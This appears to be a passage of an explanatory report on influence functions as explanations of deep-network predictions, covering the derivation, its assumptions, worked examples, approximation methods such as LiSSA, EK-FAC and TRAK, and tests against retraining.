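# Influence functions as explanations of individual predictions by deep neural networks: are they reliable?

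## What an influence function estimates

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model's output would change if one of its training examples had been given less weight or left out. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted result. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to deep neural networks, which have millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody can tell why a network produced a particular output by reading its parameters. An influence function gives one kind of explanation, a list of the training examples behind the output with a score for each, without retraining the network.

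### Explaining a prediction by its training examples

An *instance-level explanation* explains a single prediction by identifying the training examples behind it. In a typical case from *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) looked up which training photographs most affected a food-image classifier's output on a picture of a samosa. The most helpful ones showed other samosas, triangular and golden-brown. The most harmful included pictures of gyoza and apple pie, which look similar but have different labels.

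An explanation by input features would instead mark the pixels in the samosa picture that mattered most, typically by altering the picture slightly and observing the output, or by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour around that picture. Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* that such methods treat the model as fixed and explain the prediction in terms of it. They do not explain how the model came to be that way. An instance-level explanation addresses that question, since the parameters ultimately derive from the training data.

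Resemblance between raw inputs does not depend on what the model learned, so showing the reader the training pictures most like the input, its nearest neighbours, can miss how the model reached its prediction. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using the same 900 images of each. One was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, with a similarity measure based on pixels. The other was a large image network with only its last layer retrained. Both correctly classified a certain picture of a fish. For the support vector machine, influence faded with distance in pixels, fish close to the test picture mostly helped, and dogs mostly hurt. For the network, distance in pixels mattered much less, and one of the most helpful training images was a dog. A list of nearest neighbours in pixel space would have been identical for the two models, so it would not have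 shown this difference.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The *loss* on an example is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on it, and the *training loss* is the average loss over all the training examples. Training searches for parameters that make the training loss small.

The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum of the training loss, every slope is zero. Individual examples usually still have nonzero gradients, so changing the parameters slightly could lower the loss on any one of them, but these gradients cancel out when added together.

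The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. The larger the curvature in a direction, the more a small step that way raises the loss. For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, or a trillion for a network with a million parameters, so nobody inverts it directly for a deep network.

### The leave-one-out effect

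Suppose a model has trained on n examples, and someone wants to know what one of them, z, contributed to the output on a test example t. The direct way is to delete z, train again on the remaining n − 1 and compare. The *leave-one-out effect* of z on t is the actual change that results. Researchers usually measure it on the loss:

leave-one-out effect = (loss on t after training without z) − (loss on t after training with z)

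Computing the loss on t requires a label, and the true one may be unknown. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the label need not be the true one. To explain an output whether or not it is correct, one can use the model's own answer as the label. The loss then measures how weakly the model supports that answer.

The definition is easy to understand, which Hammoudeh and Lowd consider its greatest strength. It also treats an example as highly responsible for a prediction only if removing that example, while keeping the rest of the training set, would change the prediction a lot. If two examples carry the same information, deleting either may change almost nothing, even though deleting both would change the prediction a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate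 effects.

Measuring leave-one-out effects directly is impractical for a whole training set because it takes n + 1 training runs for n examples. If training has a random component, it takes even more, since one has to average over repeated runs to separate the effect of a deletion from chance. An influence function is meant to estimate the same effects from the single model one already has.

### Deriving the estimate

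Koh and Liang give the standard derivation. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, and R(θ) for the training loss, the average of L over the n examples. In that average z has weight 1/n. Now give it a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the altered loss:

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

When ε = 0, this is ordinary training, so θ(0) denotes the trained parameters. When ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels the weight of z, so θ(−1/n) denotes the parameters from retraining without z. The aim is to estimate θ(−1/n) from θ(0) without repeating the minimisation.

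At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Let Δ = θ(ε) − θ(0) be the change in the parameters. For small ε this change is small, and one can replace each gradient by its value at θ(0) plus its rate of change times Δ. The rate of change of ∇R is the Hessian H. Writing g(z) for the gradient of the loss on z at the trained parameters, and H(z) for the second derivatives of that one loss, this gives

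∇R(θ(0)) + ε g(z) + (H + ε H(z)) Δ ≈ 0

The first term vanishes, because the trained parameters already minimise R. The term ε H(z) Δ multiplies two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. What remains is H Δ ≈ −ε g(z), and hence

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(z)

Setting ε = −1/n gives the predicted change in the parameters when z goes: Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z). By the chain rule, a small change Δ in the parameters changes the loss on t by about g(t) · Δ, the slopes of the test loss times the step taken. Putting the two together gives the *influence score* of z for t:

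score(z, t) = (1/n) g(t) · H⁻¹ g(z)

The influence score of a training example z on a test example t is the predicted change in the loss on t if the model had been trained without z. A positive score means the loss would have risen, so z is *helpful* for that prediction. A negative score means the loss would have fallen, so z is *harmful*. Hammoudeh and Lowd also call helpful examples *proponents* and harmful ones *opponents*.

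Papers differ on the sign of influence. Koh and Liang, and later Zhu and Cangelosi, report the effect of adding weight to an example, so a helpful example gets a negative value. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give helpful examples positive values, as this report does. Many papers also leave out the factor 1/n, which does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every example.

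### What the derivation assumes

Each step relies on an assumption. The loss must be twice differentiable, or the Hessian does not exist. The training loss must be strictly convex, meaning that it forms a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, which guarantees one minimum and an invertible Hessian. The parameters must be at that minimum, or the term ∇R(θ(0)) is not zero. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) starts by removing weight instead of adding it, and needs the same conditions on the loss.

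The formula can be inaccurate when the loss is not smooth. Koh and Liang tested it on a linear support vector machine, whose loss has a kink where the second derivative does not exist. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero, the scores considerably overestimated the effects of removing training examples. When they replaced the loss with a close, smooth approximation and left the rest of the model unchanged, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95.

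A deep network usually violates the other two conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues observe that its loss surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train it to a minimum. The usual fixes make the Hessian invertible, but they also change the quantity the score estimates. So for a deep network, the derivation shows where the formula comes from but doesn't guarantee that the scores are right.

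### What each factor contributes

The score is the product of the training example's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the test example's gradient. Koh and Liang examine these factors in logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability for each of two labels. The gradient for a training example is then proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Examples that the model fits with confidence therefore have almost no gradient and almost no influence, while outliers and mislabelled examples tend to score high because the model fits them badly and their gradients are large.

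Zhu and Cangelosi use this to search for labelling errors. They computed the influence score of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for the prediction on that same image. They judged sixteen of the twenty highest-scoring images to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If many examples constrain the parameters in some direction, the training loss curves steeply there, and dividing by that large curvature shrinks the effect of any one example. Where the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly, a gradient of the same size moves them much further. Two training examples with gradients of equal size can therefore have very different influence scores.

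Koh and Liang tested whether these factors matter by leaving each one out in turn when calculating influence for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the factor for training loss, many images that should have scored close to zero looked influential. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 appeared harmful. This pattern is an artefact, because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images can't be negative either and the labels alone determine the sign. In the full calculation, many of the harmful images were 7s drawn in a way that made the test image look less like a 7 to the classifier.

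The test gradient makes the score specific to one prediction. A training example can change the parameters substantially and still score near zero for a given test example t, if changing the parameters in that direction has little effect on the loss on t.

### A worked example

The smallest useful case is a model with one parameter, θ, which estimates the centre of some numbers. The data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number z is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The gradient for z is θ − z. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1, and all the assumptions hold exactly.

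The gradient for the 10 at the trained parameter is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts the parameter by (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of the remaining points, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

For a test value of 1, the test gradient is 4 − 1 = 3, so the predicted change in loss is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The actual change is −4, as the loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5. For a test value of 3, the gradient is 1 and the predicted change is −1.5, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot drop below zero. The actual change is 0, because the estimate moves from one unit above the test value to one unit below it, leaving the squared error the same.

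The same arithmetic for all four numbers gives the following.

| Number removed | Shift of the mean: predicted | true | Loss on test value 1: predicted | true | Loss on test value 3: predicted | true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +2.25 | +3.50 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.50 | +2.22 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.75 | +1.06 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −4.50 | −4.00 | −1.50 | 0.00 |

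For the test value of 3, the order from most helpful to most harmful is correct. But if we explained the prediction by the example with the largest absolute score, we would choose the 10, the only one of the four whose removal leaves the loss unchanged.

There are two separate errors here. The first is that the estimated shift of the mean is always three quarters of the true shift. This happens because the derivation dropped the term for the example's own contribution to the curvature. Removing the example removes that contribution too, so the mean shifts more than the formula predicts. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's *leverage*, roughly the share of the fit that it determines. Here each number has a leverage of 1/4, so dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives the exact answer, −2. With 4,000 numbers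 instead of four, the correction would hardly matter.

The other error comes from treating the test loss as linear over a distance where it clearly curves. Correcting the shift does not fix this, because following the straight line for the full two units would predict −2 for the test value of 3, which is worse. Removing this error requires recomputing the test loss at the new estimate.

The first error also occurs in larger models, even when they meet the convexity assumption. Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regressions to image, text and audio data, deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, refitted the models, and compared the actual effects with the estimates. The standard formula typically underestimated the effects, while their rescaled version estimated them closely. On a set of film reviews, the two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters, but the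 standard one became less accurate as Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of examples. Deep networks commonly have more parameters than training examples, which is a reason for caution about using the standard formula on them, separate from the problem of their irregular loss surfaces.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

The name comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot badly distort. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) uses what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how it responds to small disturbances in the data. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, applied the idea to finding influential cases in a fitted regression, and the formula for the parameter change goes back to them. Cook (1986) objected that Hampel's curve depends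 on the true distribution behind the data, and wrote that for diagnosing a fitted model it "may be more of a hindrance than a help". The data sets of that period were tiny; one of Cook and Weisberg's had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017. They approximated the product with the inverse Hessian without building the matrix, and proposed that the resulting scores could explain the predictions of neural networks.

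### What "reliable" could mean

That proposal can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Sindlinger and colleagues point out, for instance, that a training example may score high because of some feature that merely tends to occur alongside the one of interest. Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish influence within one trained model from its average over many training runs, and exact values from mere rankings. A claim that influence functions are reliable explanations might mean any of the following:

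- The scores match the leave-one-out effect, in size or at least in order.
- The scores correctly answer some other well-defined question about the training data.
- A second training run on the same data, with different random choices, yields much the same list of examples.
- The list depends on what the model learned, and changes if one scrambles the model's parameters.
- A person who reads the list can see why those examples bear on the prediction.
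- Deleting the top-ranked examples together and retraining changes the prediction more than deleting random ones.
- The top-ranked examples contain the fact or pattern that the prediction required.

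## How the score is computed for a deep network

The formula score(z, t) = (1/n) g(t) · H⁻¹ g(z) contains the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with p parameters, Koh and Liang estimate that building the matrix from n training examples takes roughly np² operations and inverting it takes p³. With a million parameters, the inversion takes 10¹⁸ operations and storing the matrix takes four terabytes. With a billion parameters, the inversion takes 10²⁷ operations, and a chip that performs 10¹⁵ a second would need some 30,000 years. Influence scores for a deep network therefore have to be approximated. Some methods solve the original equations iteratively, others replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix, and the crudest leave it out. The choice of method can change which training examples score highest.

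### One product per test example

The score needs only the product of the inverse Hessian with a gradient, never the inverse itself. Since the Hessian is symmetric, the inverse can go with the test gradient:

s = H⁻¹ g(t), and then score(z, t) = (1/n) s · g(z)

Koh and Liang compute s once for each test example and reuse it for every training example. Finding s means solving H s = g(t), a system of p equations in p unknowns. Iterative methods start from a guess and correct it repeatedly, and each correction requires only the product of H with a known vector v. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation, which already supplies the gradients in training, can calculate the product without forming H, using about as much computation as a gradient requires.

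One must still compute the gradient of every training example and take its dot product with s. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that this pass over the training set can be a substantial part of the total computation when the aim is to find the most influential examples, as it usually is when explaining a prediction.

### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

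The method of conjugate gradients solves H s = g(t) by finding the s that minimises ½ s · H s − s · g(t). It uses all the curvature in H and reaches the exact answer after p steps, though Koh and Liang report that far fewer give a good approximation. Each step goes through the whole training set and takes about np operations.

The method assumes that the surface is a bowl. The *eigenvalues* of the Hessian are the curvatures along a set of p perpendicular directions, and all of them must be positive. If one is negative, the surface keeps falling in that direction and has no lowest point. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* when they computed influence over about 600 million parameters in a model that handles images and text. The solver repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early. As they raised the number of steps from 10 to 40 to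 160, the largest absolute score rose from 0.19 to 0.35 to 3.31, and none of the ten top-ranked training examples after 10 steps were in the top ten after 160.

LiSSA, a method that Koh and Liang took from work on fast optimisation, makes each step much cheaper by looking at one randomly drawn training example at a time. It starts from r₀ = g(t) and repeats

rⱼ = g(t) + (I − Hⱼ) rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the example drawn at step j. The recursion is a matrix version of the geometric series 1/μ = 1 + (1 − μ) + (1 − μ)² + …, and on average it converges to H⁻¹ g(t). Koh and Liang scale the loss down so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1, since otherwise the series can blow up. A step costs about p operations instead of np, at the price of random noise, which one reduces by averaging several repeats.

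Koh and Liang computed accurate scores on 55,000 MNIST images using 10 repeats of 5,000 steps, or 50,000 draws, which is fewer than the number of images. A single repeat also identified the most influential images, but with more noise. However, the model was a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and a penalty on large parameters, which keeps the curvature away from zero. The method is harder to use on deep networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes the step size as difficult to tune and says that convergence can take thousands of steps for each test example.

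The recursion converges slowly along flat directions, where the eigenvalues are small. Along a direction with eigenvalue μ, the share of the answer still missing after J steps is (1 − μ)ᴶ⁺¹. Nothing is missing after the first step when μ = 1, but when μ = 0.001, about 90% is missing after 100 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the equivalent expression for a similar recursion. In its experiments, agreement with retraining rose steeply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off.

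### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

Most later work changes the matrix before solving the linear system. By the chain rule, a network's Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and the second from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, G, keeps only the first term, which amounts to treating the outputs as linear in the parameters near their trained values. Since the usual losses are convex in the outputs, G has no negative eigenvalues.

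Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, explain when the substitution is harmless. The discarded term is weighted by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, so it is close to zero if the model fits every training example almost perfectly. It also becomes negligible in very wide networks under certain training conditions. G can leave out important curvature early in training, or if training stopped well before the model reached a good fit.

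Multiplying a vector by G takes about as much computation as multiplying it by H, so using G improves stability but not speed. The added stability does not guarantee a solution. Yao and colleagues found that the error of their Gauss-Newton solves did not fall reliably even with heavy damping.

### Damping

G can still have eigenvalues of zero. Each training example adds curvature in at most one direction per network output, so 55,000 images with ten classes cover at most 550,000 directions. A network with a million parameters then has at least 450,000 directions with zero curvature, so G has no inverse.

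*Damping* adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix, which turns every eigenvalue μ into μ + λ. Any positive λ makes all the eigenvalues of G positive, but with the full Hessian, λ must be larger than the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image network that had not converged. Damping works like a penalty on moving the parameters, so it also changes what the score measures.

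It can also change the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its Hessian has eigenvalue 1 along the first and 0.001 along the second. Let the test gradient be (1, 1). Training example z₁ has a large gradient in the steep direction, (2, 0), and z₂ has a tiny one in the flat direction, (0, 0.01). Without the factor 1/n, the scores are as follows.

| Calculation | Score of z₁ | Score of z₂ |
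|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse, no damping | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Damping 0.001 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Damping 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.91 |
| Damping 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.10 |
| No damping, series stopped after 100 steps | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Hessian left out | 2.00 | 0.01 |

Without damping, z₂ is five times as influential as z₁. With damping of 0.01, it is less than half as influential, because damping reduces the multiplier in the flat direction from 1/0.001 = 1,000 to 1/0.011 ≈ 91 but barely changes the one in the steep direction. The ranking reverses at a damping of about 0.004. Stopping the LiSSA series after 100 steps, here with the true Hessian at every step, has almost the same effect as damping of 0.01. Anyone who stops the recursion early is therefore adding damping without choosing how much.

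Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured how much this matters in real networks. They used the *linear datamodeling score*. To compute it, one retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, predicts each retrained model's output by summing the scores of the examples in its subset, and takes the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. For influence functions computed with conjugate gradients, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this correlation. The best settings varied between data sets and models.

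*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports that the low-curvature directions, which damping suppresses, are essential for good influence estimates. The two findings are compatible, since Wang and colleagues observed that the linear datamodeling score often rises to a single peak and then falls as damping grows. The score probably rises at first because damping suppresses the flattest directions, where small errors in the curvature distort the estimates most. Finding the peak by trial would require retraining the model, which influence functions are meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues offer a rule for choosing λ without retraining. It worked on a range of standard benchmarks, but many published scores were computed with a default value.

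### K-FAC and EK-FAC

LiSSA and conjugate gradients have to be rerun for every new test example. K-FAC instead fits an approximation to G once, in a form that takes little compute to invert, and reuses it for every test example. The approximation relies on two assumptions.

K-FAC treats the curvature between different layers as zero, so G splits into one block per layer. It then approximates each block. For a single training example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input u and an error signal δ that comes back from the layers above. The exact block averages a combination of u and δ over the examples. K-FAC averages them separately, into a matrix A for the inputs and a matrix B for the error signals, and approximates the block by their *Kronecker product*, the matrix that contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of B. The approximation is accurate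 if inputs and error signals are statistically independent.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block has 10¹² entries and takes about 10¹⁸ operations to invert. A and B have a million entries each, and inverting both takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations. Estimating them takes one pass over the training data. K-FAC ignores the links between layers, and it also loses any relationship between inputs and error signals on individual examples. Hong and colleagues give the example of input patterns that produce both strong activations and large errors.

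EK-FAC partly fixes this by keeping the directions that K-FAC finds but measuring the curvature along each one directly, with another pass over the data. K-FAC instead multiplies an eigenvalue of A by an eigenvalue of B. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that EK-FAC's result is at least as close to the true block as K-FAC's, measured by the squared differences between entries. EK-FAC does not correct errors in the directions. Unlike an iterative solver, neither method becomes more accurate with more computing time.

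The low compute requirement has made it practical to use influence functions on large models. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have already applied them to language models with 50 billion parameters.

### Compressed gradients: TRAK and TrackStar

Even when the inverse takes little compute, the training gradients are hard to store or recompute. For a language model with 10⁸ parameters and five million training sentences, storing them all would take two petabytes, and recomputing them for every new question is slow. A *random projection* multiplies each gradient by a random matrix and keeps only k numbers, with k far smaller than p. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. The shorter gradients can be stored once, and the curvature matrix shrinks to k by k.

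TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, also uses such a projection. It approximates the model's output as a linear function of the parameters, projects the gradients of that output, and applies an approximate leave-one-out formula for linear models. The full formula divides by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, as Rubinstein and Hopkins do to rescale influence functions. In practice, Park and colleagues omit this division because it made little difference, and they average the scores over several trained models.

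In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each step introduces. The leave-one-out formula adds little error, but the linear approximation adds an error of the same order of magnitude as the influence being estimated. TRAK therefore does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples. If k is large enough, it does still separate examples with a large influence on the test example from those with almost none.

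The proviso is important because projection shrinks large influences more than small ones. Tong and colleagues prove that the score is multiplied by about k/p when the test example is identical to a training example, but by about the square root of k/p when the two are unrelated. In a three-class model with 200 parameters, they divided the 5th percentile of absolute influence among identical pairs by the 95th percentile among unrelated pairs. This ratio was 1.66 for the true influence, 1.42 when the projection kept three quarters of the dimensions, 0.89 when it kept a quarter, and 0.42 when it kept a tenth. With only a tenth of the dimensions, many unrelated examples therefore outscored identical ones.

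A deep network's projection discards far more, since keeping 8,192 numbers out of 10⁸ leaves less than a ten-thousandth. It is uncertain how far the result carries over, because Tong and colleagues prove their main theorems only for models with fewer parameters than training examples. TRAK's developers were puzzled to find that keeping more dimensions could make the scores worse. Wang and colleagues trace this to damping. A larger projected matrix is closer to having no inverse, so it needs more damping. Once they tuned the damping in their experiment, more dimensions gave better scores.

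TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025 for language models, builds its k by k matrix from the compressed gradients themselves. It averages the product of each gradient with itself, which takes only one pass over the training data. The result is called the *empirical Fisher* matrix. TrackStar also mixes in the gradients of the test examples, to give less weight to directions that nearly all of them share. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher only loosely follows the Hessian, and that it uses the labels in the data, whereas K-FAC uses labels drawn from the model's predictions.

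Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC and EK-FAC on a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Under the same compression scheme, the two gave nearly the same ranking of candidate sentences, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. When they replaced random projection with a low-rank approximation of the test gradients, the correlation with the projected versions dropped to between 0.20 and 0.75. The comparison covers only 16 pairs of test sentences for each of four grammatical phenomena, but it suggests that the method of compressing the gradients can change the ranking much more than the choice between these two curvature matrices.

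### Unit-normalized scores

TrackStar also multiplies both gradients by the inverse square root of the curvature matrix and scales each to length one before taking their dot product. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the transformed gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1. This keeps a few training examples with very large gradients from topping the list of influential examples for every prediction. Sindlinger and colleagues apply the same change to all the methods they compare.

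The normalized score no longer predicts the size of any change. An example that the model already fits with confidence scores near zero under the original formula, but can now score as high as any other. In the two-parameter model with damping of 0.01, the ordinary scores predict that removing z₁ would change the test loss more than removing z₂ (1.98 versus 0.91), but the normalized scores rank z₂ far above z₁ (0.99 versus 0.10).

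### Gradient similarity

*Gradient similarity* drops the Hessian and scores a pair by g(t) · g(z), or by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It needs no curvature estimate or solver, so it takes the least computation of any method. It would agree with the influence function if the loss curved equally in every direction. It ignores the effect of the rest of the training data, which is the only reason z₂ matters in the two-parameter model.

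TracIn, a closely related method, adds up the same dot products over saved stages of training, each weighted by the learning rate (the size of the training steps) at that stage. It follows the path that training took instead of estimating what would happen at a minimum. With only the final stage, it reduces to gradient similarity. As the damping λ grows, the damped inverse approaches the identity matrix divided by λ, so the influence-function ranking also approaches that of gradient similarity.

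### Whether better curvature gives better scores

Deep networks break the assumptions behind the formula, so computing it more accurately may not bring the scores closer to the results of retraining. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to compute the full Hessian, trained on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 times on random halves of the data. The full Hessian gave linear datamodeling scores equal to or slightly higher than those from G. G split into layer blocks came next, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC.

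They also calculated how much each step from the full Hessian down to K-FAC contributed to the total loss of quality. The next table gives each step's share for a network with depth 8 and 16 units per layer, after 10 and 1,000 passes through the training data. The curvature error measures how far each approximate inverse is from undoing the true Hessian.

| Step | Curvature error, 10 passes | Curvature error, 1,000 passes | Fall in datamodeling score, 10 passes | Fall in datamodeling score, 1,000 passes |
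|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | under 1% | 72% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to layer blocks | 7% | 8% | 13% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | 51% | −2% (a gain) | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 41% | 18% | 39% |

The size of a curvature error poorly predicts how much it lowers the score. After 10 training passes, switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for 4% of the error but nearly three quarters of the fall in the score. After 1,000 passes, that switch hardly affected the score, and ignoring the links between layers lowered it most. The differences between methods also narrowed as training converged.

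Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC seems to worsen the scores much more here than in the language model of Sindlinger and colleagues, where the two methods produced almost the same ranking. Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded eigenvalues below 0.0001. Damping makes errors in small eigenvalues matter less, so its absence may explain part of the gap, but the models, data and measures also differ.

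*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* supports the same conclusion with larger gains. Its algorithm, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it with a LiSSA-style recursion. EK-FAC rescales the correction at each step so that flat and steep directions converge at similar speeds, which reduces the number of steps needed from thousands to hundreds. On a convolutional network, influence functions computed with EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.25. ASTRA reached 0.6 when averaged over several trained models. Some of the poor performance that critics have blamed on influence functions therefore came from the way people computed them.

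### Errors in the solution and errors in the equations

A score can be inaccurate because the solver stopped before reaching the answer, or because the matrix was a poor approximation of the Hessian. Solver error is easy to detect by multiplying the proposed s by the matrix and checking whether the result matches the test gradient. The conjugate-gradient runs of Yao and colleagues, whose top ten changed completely between 10 and 160 steps, had solver error. EK-FAC has essentially none because it inverts its own matrix directly, so its error comes from how that matrix approximates the Hessian.

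Errors in the matrix can pass every numerical check. Yao and colleagues also tried an empirical Fisher matrix built from 32 training examples. The solver's relative error was about one in a million, and rankings from separate sets of examples had a rank correlation of 0.993. But the 32 gradients were nearly perpendicular and covered almost none of the 600 million directions. In all other directions, the matrix consisted only of damping. Applying the inverse therefore barely changed the test gradient's direction (the cosine between the vectors before and after was 0.987), and the result was very close to gradient similarity.

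Yao and colleagues chose EK-FAC. When the target matrix was small enough to write out in full, the cosine similarity between EK-FAC's result and the exact one was at least 0.997. This comparison covers only the curvature matrix, and they list stronger validation against retraining as future work.

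## Agreement with retraining

The most direct test of influence scores is to delete training examples one at a time, retrain after each deletion, and compare the measured changes with the predicted ones. For a test example t, each of the training examples z₁ to zₘ has an influence score sᵢ for t and a leave-one-out effect eᵢ on t. Influence functions are reliable in this sense if the scores and effects correlate strongly across the m training examples. The result depends on the test example, the deleted training examples, and what counts as retraining.

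### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line. With s̄ and ē for the two averages, it is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(eᵢ − ē)²)

and it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. A few extreme pairs can dominate it. The *Spearman correlation* replaces every number with its rank and then applies the same formula, so it depends only on order.

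Order matters in an instance-level explanation because the reader sees a short list from the top of the ranking. Multiplying every score by ten would leave that list unchanged. For this reason, Basu, Pope and Feizi often prefer Spearman in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). But Geertsema and Geertsema point out in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) that neither correlation detects an error of scale. Such errors are common. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that influence functions computed with K-FAC can correlate well with retraining and still get the size of the change wrong by a large factor. A high correlation is therefore evidence that some examples mattered more than others, but not evidence of how much the loss would have changed.

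Scores can also have a perfect Spearman correlation with the actual effects and still explain a prediction badly. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the scores for a test value of 3 have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects, but the largest absolute score belongs to the one number whose removal has no effect.

### Koh and Liang's validation

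Koh and Liang first ran the test on their logistic regression for handwritten digits. They picked an arbitrary misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores for it, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for this image and, more broadly, for other test images. This model meets the assumptions of the derivation, so the result confirms that the formula works when those assumptions hold.

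"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tested a convolutional network that did not meet the assumptions behind influence functions. Because it had to be retrained repeatedly, the network had only 2,616 parameters, about a third as many as the paper's logistic regression model, and was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, which the paper handled with damping. Over the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

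This was the main evidence in 2017 that influence functions could work on a neural network. It was encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. If the top 100 images by absolute score include both strongly helpful and strongly harmful ones, getting the signs right is enough to produce a high Pearson correlation, even if the order within each group is poor.

### Basu, Pope and Feizi's experiments

Three years later, Basu and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because a network for it is small enough that they could invert its exact Hessian. They used the test flower with the highest loss and the top 16.6% of the training flowers (at most 25 flowers).

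The result depended heavily on *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters that adds curvature in every direction. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so the calculation used damping of 0.001. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening the network to eight layers also lowered it considerably.

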